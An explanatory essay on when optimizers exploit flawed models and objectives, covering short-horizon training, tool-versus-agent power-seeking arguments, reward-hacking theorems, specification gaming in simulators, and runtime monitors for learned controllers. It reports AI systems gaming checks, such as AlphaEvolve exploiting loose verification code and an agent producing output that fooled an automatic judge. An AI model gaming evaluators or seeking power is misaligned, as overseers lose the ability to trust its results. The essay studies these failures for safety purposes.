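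These are small experiments. Two of the tasks had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it. They also designed all three tasks to make the hacks possible. But the results show fairly clearly that the horizon can cause the hacking, since both methods used the same feedback.

A short horizon does not by itself make an optimizer safe. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step. The programming model could still, in its second step, write code that just returns the expected answer to each test. A solver that plans a whole day at once takes one very large step, and it will overload plant A whenever its model leaves out the river temperature. Removing the future from the objective removes a reason to gain power, but an optimizer can exploit errors in its model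 without considering the future.

### Dangerous plans without a planner that wants anything

Some researchers think this discussion puts the danger in the wrong place. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a hypothetical powerful text predictor whose builder has deliberately limited it and believes it is safe. If a user asks it how to reach some difficult goal, the most effective answer may be a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the next step and carries it out. That program would create an agent, even though the predictor that wrote it has no goals.

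MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have made a more general version of the argument. They expect most plans that would achieve an extremely ambitious technological goal to be lethal if carried out, regardless of who or what produced them. Their reason is that plans this powerful work by gathering resources and overcoming obstacles, which include people.

*Tools want to become agents*, a LessWrong post, describes a more specific way an AI could gain power. Suppose someone asks an AI for the best plan for using the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge.

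All three arguments are plausible for an AI that can write any text. They seem less plausible for a routing program whose plans consist entirely of statements such as "truck 7 visits stop 12". Such a program can't answer with a computer program or recommend putting itself in charge, because its plans can only assign trucks to stops. A plan drawn at random from its successful ones is another delivery route with the same addresses, however many routes there are to search.

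The restriction works by making some goals unreachable. If a manager asks for a plan that halves delivery costs and the cheapest route saves only 8%, the solver returns "no solution". An unrestricted planner might find one, perhaps by faking the trucks' safety inspections. Yudkowsky's argument concerns goals so hard that only very powerful plans achieve them, and no plan that can be written in the truck language is that powerful.

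A solver that doesn't seek power can still produce a harmful plan. A route that misses a hospital can kill people if the trucks carry insulin, and having forty chlorine trucks stop at once in the wrong place could be dangerous. A dispatch solver's language is just as simple, but "plant A produces 0 MW", repeated for every plant in the country on a January night, would be a disaster. Because the solver doesn't seek power, however, it won't resist correction. Staff can discard a bad plan if they notice the problem in time, and the next run won't contain a strategy for stopping them.

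The language also restricts only the output, so a general-purpose AI that writes truck routes may still know about its operators and could choose among nearly equal routes for reasons unrelated to deliveries. The argument from missing variables applies to a routing solver because its model and search contain only the delivery problem.

### Will users turn the tool into an agent?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an AI confined to making calculations for people will be less intelligent and less valuable than one that can act and learn from the results. If that is right, a company may start with a safe tool and keep extending it because each extension is profitable.

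*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that users want agents and that companies build them for sound business reasons. It also claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Solvers have become vastly faster since the 1990s and show no more drive than before, which is evidence against the idea that more effective systems are generally more driven. But those gains came from better algorithms for a fixed kind of problem, so we can infer little from them about AIs trained to complete open-ended tasks.

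Branwen's argument is harder to dismiss, because people can still extend a restricted plan language. A delivery company would find it useful if the software could also hire a temporary driver, change the price at stop 12 or send the customer a message. The first two additions widen the range of possible harm but still leave a list that somebody can check. The message is a bigger change because a free-text field can contain a promise, a threat or computer code, so the arguments about unrestricted planners start to apply.

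Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has made the main case for keeping systems bounded. His 2019 report on comprehensive AI services proposes that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of from one agent with its own goals. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* interprets him as saying that advanced AI need not seek power by default, although there may be pressures in that direction. Drexler doesn't dismiss the worry about agents, and is quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* as saying that its importance is "assumed, not debated". The post replies that anyone who can build safe systems out of tools can probably build unsafe agents with the same methods.

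Drexler's proposal describes what companies already do for truck routing. One service plans the routes, another forecasts demand, and people decide what to do with the results. His case is strongest for tasks like ordering 150 stops, where the bounded service does about as well as an agent would. It is weaker where the value lies in dealing with surprises, such as a customer who has moved or a bridge that has closed, because a system that can phone people and make decisions has a real advantage.

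Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, applied the argument to policy in a 2025 essay. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy in one system, and that governments should prevent that combination while encouraging powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. The truck solver easily passes this test because it has almost no generality, though it may be far better than any person at its task and a company may let it send routes to drivers without approval. Adding the free-text field and a language model to fill it would make the system more general, even if the company still called it route-planning software.

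People could still lose control to narrow systems. Turner's thesis describes a future in which thousands of them compete for people's attention and money, as advertising software already does, until nobody can get rid of them. He considers the details unlikely. The systems in his story don't need to resist shutdown, because the companies that profit from them have reason enough to keep them running. The danger depends on the systems influencing what people see and want, which a truck-routing solver hardly does.

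## Do stronger optimizers exploit more of a model's errors?

A solver that doesn't seek power can still exploit errors in its model. We can't tell from the operating record whether a stronger solver would exploit more of them, because solvers and models improved together. Mathematicians can hold the model fixed and work out what changes as the search gets better, and experimenters can do the same in simulators where they know the right answer.

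### Models that rank plans in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats model exploitation as a disagreement between two rankings. The paper deals with policies, which are rules that give an action, or the odds of each action, for every situation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in reality and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

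$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

In a warm week in the two-plant town, running plant A at 80 MW is better than running it at 100 MW, but the model ranks 100 MW higher.

A model can be wrong without being exploitable. If the town's planner overstates both fuel prices by 10%, every plan looks more expensive than it is, but the ranking stays correct. By the main theorem, a model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly must reverse the order of at least one pair of policies, given two assumptions. The first is that the available policies include an open set, meaning that from some starting policy the operator can shift the odds of every action slightly in any direction. The second is that some policies are better than others, both in the model and in reality.

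This is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Two rankings can differ because they put a pair in opposite orders or because one has a tie where the other doesn't. The theorem shows only that ties can't account for the whole difference.

The proof is easiest to picture with two maps of the same hilly area, where each point is a policy. Height is the policy's real value on the first map and its predicted value on the second. If the steepest way up from some point is north on the first map and north-east on the second, a short walk west-north-west goes uphill on the first and downhill on the second. The policy at the end of the walk therefore has a higher real value but a lower predicted value than the policy at the start. Such a walk exists wherever the two uphill directions differ.

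The two value functions avoid a reversal only if they increase in the same directions throughout the open set. Each is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so if their directions of increase agree in one small region, they must agree everywhere. The two functions then rank every pair of policies in the same order.

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two world models, and proved the corresponding theorem. Their proof relied on a policy's value being a weighted sum of the rewards. World models don't have this property, because an error in the probabilities at one step also changes which situations come up later. The argument with the two maps covers both reward functions and world models.

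### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to the many operational problems that have a finite list of plans, such as the possible orders of 150 delivery stops. For finite lists of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that designers can almost always find an imperfect reward function that differs from the true one only in ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no such general guarantee. But in its counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order, so there is nothing to exploit. The paper leaves open the question of when a finite list is safe. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a plant that can produce any number of megawatts.

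A reversal matters to a hard optimizer only if it changes which plan ranks first. Suppose the town also has plants C and D, which cost £60 and £61 per megawatt-hour, and the planner has swapped their prices by mistake. The model then ranks many pairs of plans in the wrong order, but the cheapest plan still runs A alone. The theorem also holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't rule out reversals in general. But the theorem shows only that a reversal exists somewhere in that set, and the reversed policies could differ in cost by a few pence.

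A reversal isn't always dangerous, either. If a careful world model has really excluded every unsafe plan, choosing the worse of two remaining plans only wastes money. A reversal is dangerous when the error that makes a plan look cheap also makes it look safe, as the missing river temperature does.

### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

The same paper derives a limit within which large reversals cannot happen. It calls a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if there are two policies such that reality favours one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model favours the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so $\varepsilon = 1$ is the most that a single step can be worth. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probability that the model gives to some set of outcomes and the real probability. If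 the discount factor is $\gamma$, the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with $\delta=0.0001$, extends the horizon to 101 steps. If each step is half an hour, the horizon grows from five and a half hours to about two days. An operator who can accept a loss of 10 instead of 1 can plan 37 steps ahead with the less accurate model.

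The paper proves that the limit is exact by constructing the worst case. A machine has two settings, one safe and one with a chance $\delta$ of permanently breaking the machine at each step. The model has the two settings swapped, so an optimizer using it picks the risky one. With $\delta=0.01$ and an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe setting earns 11 and the risky setting earns 10, a loss of exactly 1. With an effective horizon of 101 steps, the risky setting earns only 50.5 out of 101, because the machine is likely to break early enough to lose much of the reward.

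This case is so bad because the damage is permanent. A grid operator who makes a poor choice for one half hour can usually correct it in the next, so the losses add up more slowly. In this respect, the formula is too pessimistic for ordinary dispatch.

In another respect, real models will rarely satisfy its conditions, because $\delta$ is a maximum. The town's model gives a probability of 1 to full supply when A runs at 100 MW, but in a warm week the real probability is 0. That one mistake makes $\delta$ equal to 1, however accurate the model is elsewhere, and reduces the safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ to two steps. An engineer who doesn't know about the river can't know that $\delta$ is so large. The formula is more useful for showing how error and horizon interact than for certifying a particular grid.

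### Why more optimization can help and then hurt

The theorems compare policies but don't describe what happens during the search. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines the search when the errors are in the reward function. The paper uses the fact that finding the best policy is a linear program, so the search ends at a corner of the feasible region, as it does in the two-plant town.

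A factory with two controls can illustrate their explanation. The manager chooses the machine's speed $x$ and the share $y$ of maintenance to skip, both between 0 and 1. The stated objective is $x+\tfrac12 y$, because skipping maintenance saves money this month. The true value is $x-\tfrac12 y$, because skipping maintenance leads to repairs later. The search starts at $x=y=0.5$ and always moves in the direction that improves the stated objective fastest.

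| Stage of the search | Speed | Skipped maintenance | Stated objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Speed reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| Optimum | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the search raises speed twice as fast as it cuts maintenance, and the true value improves. Once the machine is at full speed, the search can raise the stated objective only by cutting more maintenance, and the true value falls. The true value at the stated objective's optimum is still higher than at the starting point, but lower than when the machine first reached full speed.

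Karwowski and colleagues optimized imperfect rewards in small artificial environments, and the true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They made the imperfect rewards by mixing the true reward with a random one. The share depends on that choice, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in industry. But in these environments, optimizing an imperfect reward usually did not make the true value drop, even when the search reached the optimum.

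Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early, which is a form of mild optimization. The designer sets an upper limit on how far the stated reward's direction can differ from the true one, and the search stops before the true value could start to fall. The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer's limit is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true value won't fall. They recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

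### Nine flawed objectives

The most direct test of optimizer strength comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed objectives across four simulators, trained neural networks of different sizes on each, and measured how well each network did on the true objective. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

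| Simulator | Flaw in the objective | Did true performance fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No |
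| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Video game | Penalty for movement too small | No |
| Video game | Survival without shooting instead of points | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes, gradually |

In one of the traffic cases, a network controls a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true aim is a short average commute, but the stated objective is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the slip road and stay there. For example, if 20 cars are travelling at 100 km/h and merging would leave all 21 cars at 90 km/h, the average speed is higher if the car stays stopped, at about 95 km/h. The larger networks had found a better solution to the stated problem, but one that fails the true aim because the stopped car never completes its commute.

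The researchers increased the optimizer's power in other ways. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the score on the stated objective roughly unchanged but lowered true performance. In the epidemic simulator, giving the network more accurate infection data through extra testing had a similar but smaller effect. In the video game, longer training on one flawed objective first raised true performance and then lowered it.

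These results support the claim that stronger optimizers exploit more errors, but some depend on what counts as the true objective. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar by using more insulin. The researchers count this as a failure because they assume a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but many patients would prefer the lower risk. In the epidemic case, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. It did worse only because the true objective included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

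The researchers also planted the flaws deliberately, so we can't infer from the five failures out of nine how often a carefully built industrial model would fail. However, some networks in the video game found an exploit the researchers had not planned, a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the clock kept running. A motionless plane survives without shooting, which is what the stated objective rewarded.

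Ordinary testing might not have revealed most of the flaws. In every case except the merging car, the stated and true objectives were positively correlated across the situations that the trained networks encountered. The abrupt failures also came with little warning, because performance could improve steadily with network size until the behaviour suddenly changed. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. On the merging car, their three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

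### A robot that walks only in its simulator

More recent work shows how an optimizer exploits a simulator learned from data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Engineers can use such a network to train a walking policy without running the real robot.

Singh trained several simulators on the available 200-second recording and then trained policies inside them. In simulators with a single prediction network, the policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 trials. When Singh ran the same policies in a physics program, they fell in all 80 trials. During training, the policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a working policy does. The recording contained no falls, so the simulators predicted that the robot would stay upright in those situations.

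A common safeguard is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward, which should keep the policy in familiar situations. In one larger simulator, the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward the robot could get by walking, so the policy learned to fall over immediately, and trials shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of the poor performance of these larger simulators to two design mistakes.

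Better predictions did not reliably fix the problem. Singh took a published simulator in which policies did learn to walk and adjusted it to match the physics program more closely. All 18 adjusted copies predicted the robot's movements better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. The most informative check was whether a policy already known to walk still walked when run in each simulator. That check requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

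The study has a single author and covers one robot walking on flat ground, and its "real" physics was also a simulation. It varied the simulator, not the strength of the optimizer. It is relevant to hard optimization because a model's average accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence of its accuracy in the regions an optimizer will search. A dispatch model that predicts last year's costs very well may be inaccurate for plans that a new solver might choose, since last year's operators avoided those plans.

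### Automatic checkers

An optimizer can also exploit the program that checks its answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly while an automatic evaluator scores the results and keeps the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

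Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from checking a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $(x-0.11)(x-0.19)$ passes every test but is negative between 0.11 and 0.19. A random function is unlikely to fail only between the test points, but a search in which negative values improve the score will favor functions that do. Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code, such as scoring that was too lenient on approximate solutions.

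Industrial models contain similar approximations. A schedule that keeps a tank's level within limits at the start of every hour may still let it overflow between those times. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an assembly simulator that counts a part as correctly inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Minimizing assembly time could therefore lead a solver to choose insertions that are just deep enough to count.

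Optimizers can also exploit soft constraints. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may score higher by breaking a constraint, even after the penalty. A dispatch solver can do the same with a line limit. The guide recommends a much larger penalty. Making the constraint absolute is safer where a feasible plan always exists.

Other researchers found that they could close particular loopholes. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an AI agent learned during training to produce output that confused an automatic judge into accepting wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a second reviewer that inspects each high-scoring program and rejects those that exploit the scoring. Without this check, a single cheating program can make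 the rest of the search worthless, because evolutionary systems build new programs from their highest-scoring old ones and the cheat can spread.

Mathematicians can sometimes close every loophole in a checker at once. For one of the 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues had other AI systems prove that the construction worked for all cases and then write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Stronger search can't get a false result past a correct proof checker. The proof for a harder version of the problem was too difficult to formalise, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. On a power grid, even a perfect proof checker would miss physical conditions left out of the model, such as a warm river.

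These cases show that capable search finds loopholes, but they are weak evidence about whether stronger search finds more. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much. The expensive model needed about half as many attempts to reach a good score on one problem, but the comparison did not measure cheating.

### Why an exact solver has nothing left to exploit

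The networks in the traffic simulator got worse as they grew because the small ones had not found the best solution to the stated problem. An exact solver is in a different position. Let $X$ be the set of feasible plans and $f(x)$ the cost of plan $x$ in the model. The solver returns

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x\in X} f(x),$$

and neither $X$ nor $f$ depends on how the solver searches. If it has proved that $x^*$ is the only optimal plan, then a solver a million times faster will return the same plan, and the real result will be the same too. In the town, more computing power can't make the warm-week shortage any worse.

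An exact solver already optimizes a given model as fully as possible, so the argument that some failures appear only at higher levels of optimization power is weaker for such solvers.

Exact solvers can also reveal flaws sooner in testing. An exact solver in the traffic simulator would have stopped the car on the slip road in the first trial, and the engineers would have corrected the objective before using it. A weaker optimizer could have left the same flaw hidden for years, until somebody installed a stronger one. However, testing reveals only the flaws that matter on the days tested. California's reliability step, for example, failed only when supply was short.

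MISO's solver stops at an optimality gap of 0.1%, which limits how much cheaper another plan could be in the model but not how much worse that plan could be in reality. Two plans with the same or almost the same modelled cost might leave very different amounts of spare voltage control, and the solver's choice among exactly tied optimal plans is arbitrary. A stronger solver might therefore return a worse plan than the old one, but it might equally return a better one. It would systematically return the worse plan only if the model's errors made that plan look slightly cheaper.

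Better search could also change the plans of software that doesn't prove how close its plans are to optimal, such as UPS's routing system. The effect depends on the kind of error in the model. Suppose many plans have the same real cost, and the model's errors in estimating those costs are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100. On average, the plan that looks cheapest will cost more than the model predicts, and the excess grows with the number of plans the optimizer compares.

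| Plans compared | Average underestimate of the chosen plan's cost |
|---|---|
| 10 | £154 |
| 1,000 | £324 |
| 1,000,000 | £486 |

Comparing 100,000 times as many plans makes the underestimate only about three times as large. All the plans actually cost the same, so the operator is disappointed but no worse off.

Rare, large errors are one reason harm can appear suddenly as optimizers improve, as it did in four of the nine experiments. Suppose one plan in a million looks excellent but would wreck a turbine. An optimizer that compares a thousand random plans has a 0.1% chance of finding it. One that compares a million has a 63% chance, and an exact solver always finds it. An operator who replaces a weak heuristic with an exact solver should therefore expect new failures once, soon after the change, rather than a continuing increase as solvers get faster.

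### Where added strength still matters

Operators mostly use faster solvers on bigger problems, with more possible actions, more detail or a longer horizon. Each of these changes can give the solver new model errors to exploit.

Finer control is the simplest case. If the town's operator can set plant A only to 0, 40 or 80 MW, the cheapest plan runs A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW, for £2,600 an hour. By luck, this plan respects the river limit that the model leaves out. If new equipment allows steps of 20 MW, the solver sets A to 100 MW, which exceeds the river limit and leaves the town 20 MW short. The solver was exact both times, and only the list of options changed. Something similar happened when Pan and colleagues gave their simulated car finer control of its acceleration. Coarse steps are not a dependable safeguard, though, because steps of 50 MW would also have allowed the solver to set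 A to 100 MW.

Adding a new kind of action to a model also adds assumptions. Suppose the town starts paying factories £15 per megawatt-hour to reduce their demand by up to 30 MW. In the model, they always comply, so the solver uses the full 30 MW and the modelled cost falls from £2,000 to £1,850 an hour. If only half of the reduction arrives, the town is 15 MW short even in cool weather. Adding an option can never raise the modelled cost of the best plan, even if the option is untested, because the solver can ignore it.

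More detail can also remove errors. A larger model that includes the river temperature would prevent the original shortage. But a larger model is safer only if the new parts are accurate where the solver will use them.

Small errors grow over a longer planning horizon. In one of the robot simulators that Singh trained on six million examples, the average prediction error was 0.10 one step ahead, 0.39 after 100 steps and 5.9 after 368, measured in units of each quantity's normal variation. The predictions were useless by the end, so an exact optimizer planning 368 steps ahead would have found the best plan for the simulator's inaccurate version of the robot.

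Solving again with new data limits this effect, but some early decisions are hard to reverse. If a solver plans a month ahead using a mistaken forecast of heavy rain, it may empty a reservoir in the first week, and the water will already be gone when new data arrives in the second.

An optimizer makes some parts of a model matter more than others, so researchers have tried to improve those parts first. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that must cross a windy area through a narrow gap in a wall. The simulator first learns from random movements. A second program, the critic, then searches for places where the simulator's errors affect the agent's policy, and later rounds of training concentrate on the gap until the simulator predicts the wind there accurately.

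UPS did something similar by hand when its engineers followed the first ORION routes by car. The method works well when trying a bad plan only makes a few parcels late. It is much harder to apply to a power grid, because an operator can't cause a blackout to check the model's prediction. The operator has to test risky plans in a more detailed simulator, which will have its own errors.

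## What changes when the optimizer is a learned or general-purpose AI?

Engineers write the equations in a conventional dispatch or routing model, and other engineers can read them. A learned controller learns from data how its actions affect the world, so nobody can check its model line by line. A general-purpose AI, such as a large language model, adds another problem, because it has information about many things outside its task and may be able to act on them. Specialised learned controllers already have a short operating record, including the well-documented case of Google's cooling systems.

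### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. In August 2018 Google announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly at several data centres.

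*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The system discards actions whose results it can't predict confidently, then chooses the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the instructions against a separate set of limits. Staff can end AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules.

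Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and about 30% below it nine months later. Google kept the system within a narrow range of operating conditions and accepted smaller savings as a result. It built the safety margin into the constraints and let the system look for the best action within them.

### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related controller in much more detail. Google and DeepMind tested it with the equipment company Trane on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller could change 12 settings, including the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps running. Each setting had a fixed range, such as 40 to 52°F for each chiller's target water temperature.

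The controller also had to obey 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the 59, because it chose the settings itself. The sensor readings also depended on the weather and the building, so it had to predict them. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the 59 constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. If the networks' predictions for a reading had mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the controller kept the combination only if

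$$\mu + \sigma \le u,$$

where $u$ is the upper limit. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the mean prediction is 44.5°F. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.3°F, but not if it is 0.8°F.

The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, it tried a promising combination with an uncertain result to learn from it. A building can tolerate these small experiments because water that is slightly too warm for a few minutes does little harm, but a grid operator could not experiment so freely with voltage.

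The building's management system rechecked each command and could change it before it reached the equipment. The building's existing rules ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch to allow AI control. Those rules took over again automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable settings. Google and Trane could each stop the AI manually, and only Trane could then restart it.

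The controller cut energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. Each trial lasted three months and alternated daily between the AI and the existing rules. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from two field experiments, not a long-term rollout.

The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe its core algorithm as similar to theirs. For safety, whether a system is called reinforcement learning matters less than how it works. Both systems use a learned model to predict the results of many possible actions and then search for the best one, so they resemble a solver with a learned world model. In the two buildings, that model covered 50 sensor readings and 12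 settings, and left out the people who could switch the controller off. So the argument that a dispatch solver doesn't seek power because its model leaves out its operators applies here too.

### What the learned model got wrong

At first, the neural networks' predictions did not depend on the settings the networks were supposed to choose. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict past energy use accurately from the weather and the demand for cooling, but those predictions were useless for control. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the result with what cooling experts expected. They fixed it partly by training only on data from periods of AI control, though they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

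Writing the constraints was also difficult. The building managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their constraints conflicted, which at times left the controller with no acceptable settings. Others ruled out actions that were routine under the old rules. The researchers and Trane had to correct the list during the trials. If this is so hard for a cooling plant, a complete specification for a larger operation will probably need a long trial period too.

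One of the controller's improvements shows how it might exploit a faulty sensor. The main water supply had an upper limit of 45°F. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, although they were measuring nearly the same water. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading exactly to its limit. Luo and colleagues count this as a successful correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which is right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But if the main sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was 2°F too warm, and a safety check that relied on that sensor would not have detected the problem.

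### A short program for Google's computers

Google's cluster scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, other jobs can't use those processors. To reduce this waste, Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for choosing among machines.

Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs and $m$ the share of its free memory. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* gives the rule as

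$$\text{score} = -\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has $c=m=0.5$ and scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 128 GB free scores about −4.9, because taking the job would leave it with a lot of memory and few cores to use it.

Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Google tested the rule in a simulator on workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen before introducing it across all its data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

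Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to assign the jobs. According to the white paper, the program performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) likewise identifies the difficulty of understanding neural networks as a key obstacle to using them for scheduling. Its solution is to train a network and then a simpler decision tree that imitates it.

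Reading the code does not show everything that will happen when thousands of machines use it. For example, the formula favours emptier machines, so it might leave too few with room for very large jobs. An engineer can see that possibility in the formula but needs data to find out whether it matters. With a neural network, the engineer might not know what to look for in the data.

### A monitor and a backup controller

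The cooling systems combine a controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler one that can take over. Engineers call a general form of this design the Simplex architecture. (It is unrelated to the simplex method for linear programming.) As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains, it has a high-performance main controller, a safe backup controller and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems.

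Suppose a server room must not exceed 30°C. In the worst case it warms by 0.5°C a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and the backup needs two minutes to start cooling. The monitor can safely leave the main controller in charge for another minute if

$$T + r(\Delta+d) \le T_{\max},$$

where $T$ is the temperature now, $r$ the fastest rate of warming, $\Delta$ the time between checks and $d$ the backup's delay. With these numbers, the monitor must switch to the backup once the room is above 28.5°C. The proof doesn't mention how the main controller makes its decisions, so it holds for a neural network that nobody understands and for any stronger one that replaces it.

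This separation is the main attraction because it lets operators use a new controller sooner, with a monitor and a backup in place. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) says methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years to decades after the controllers themselves. The backup may perform worse than the new controller, though, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) acknowledges, so switching to it often would reduce the benefit of using the new controller.

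A poor backup also restricts the main controller. If the backup takes six minutes to start cooling, the monitor has to switch to it at 26.5°C. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this restriction by calculating the safe region for the current conditions and choosing among several backups. Their design for path-following mobile robots remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

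The guarantee still depends on a model, though a much smaller one. Since a warmer room needs less cooling, an optimizing controller will tend to hold the server room close to 28.5°C. If new computers raise the rate of warming to 0.8°C a minute, the room can reach 30.9°C before the backup starts cooling. A sensor that reads 1°C too low would also break the guarantee. But engineers can measure a rate, a delay and a sensor error far more easily than they can verify a neural network's predictions for every kind of weather.

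The monitor and the backup must also fail independently of the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors. Two controllers that rely on the same miscalibrated thermometer can be wrong at the same time.

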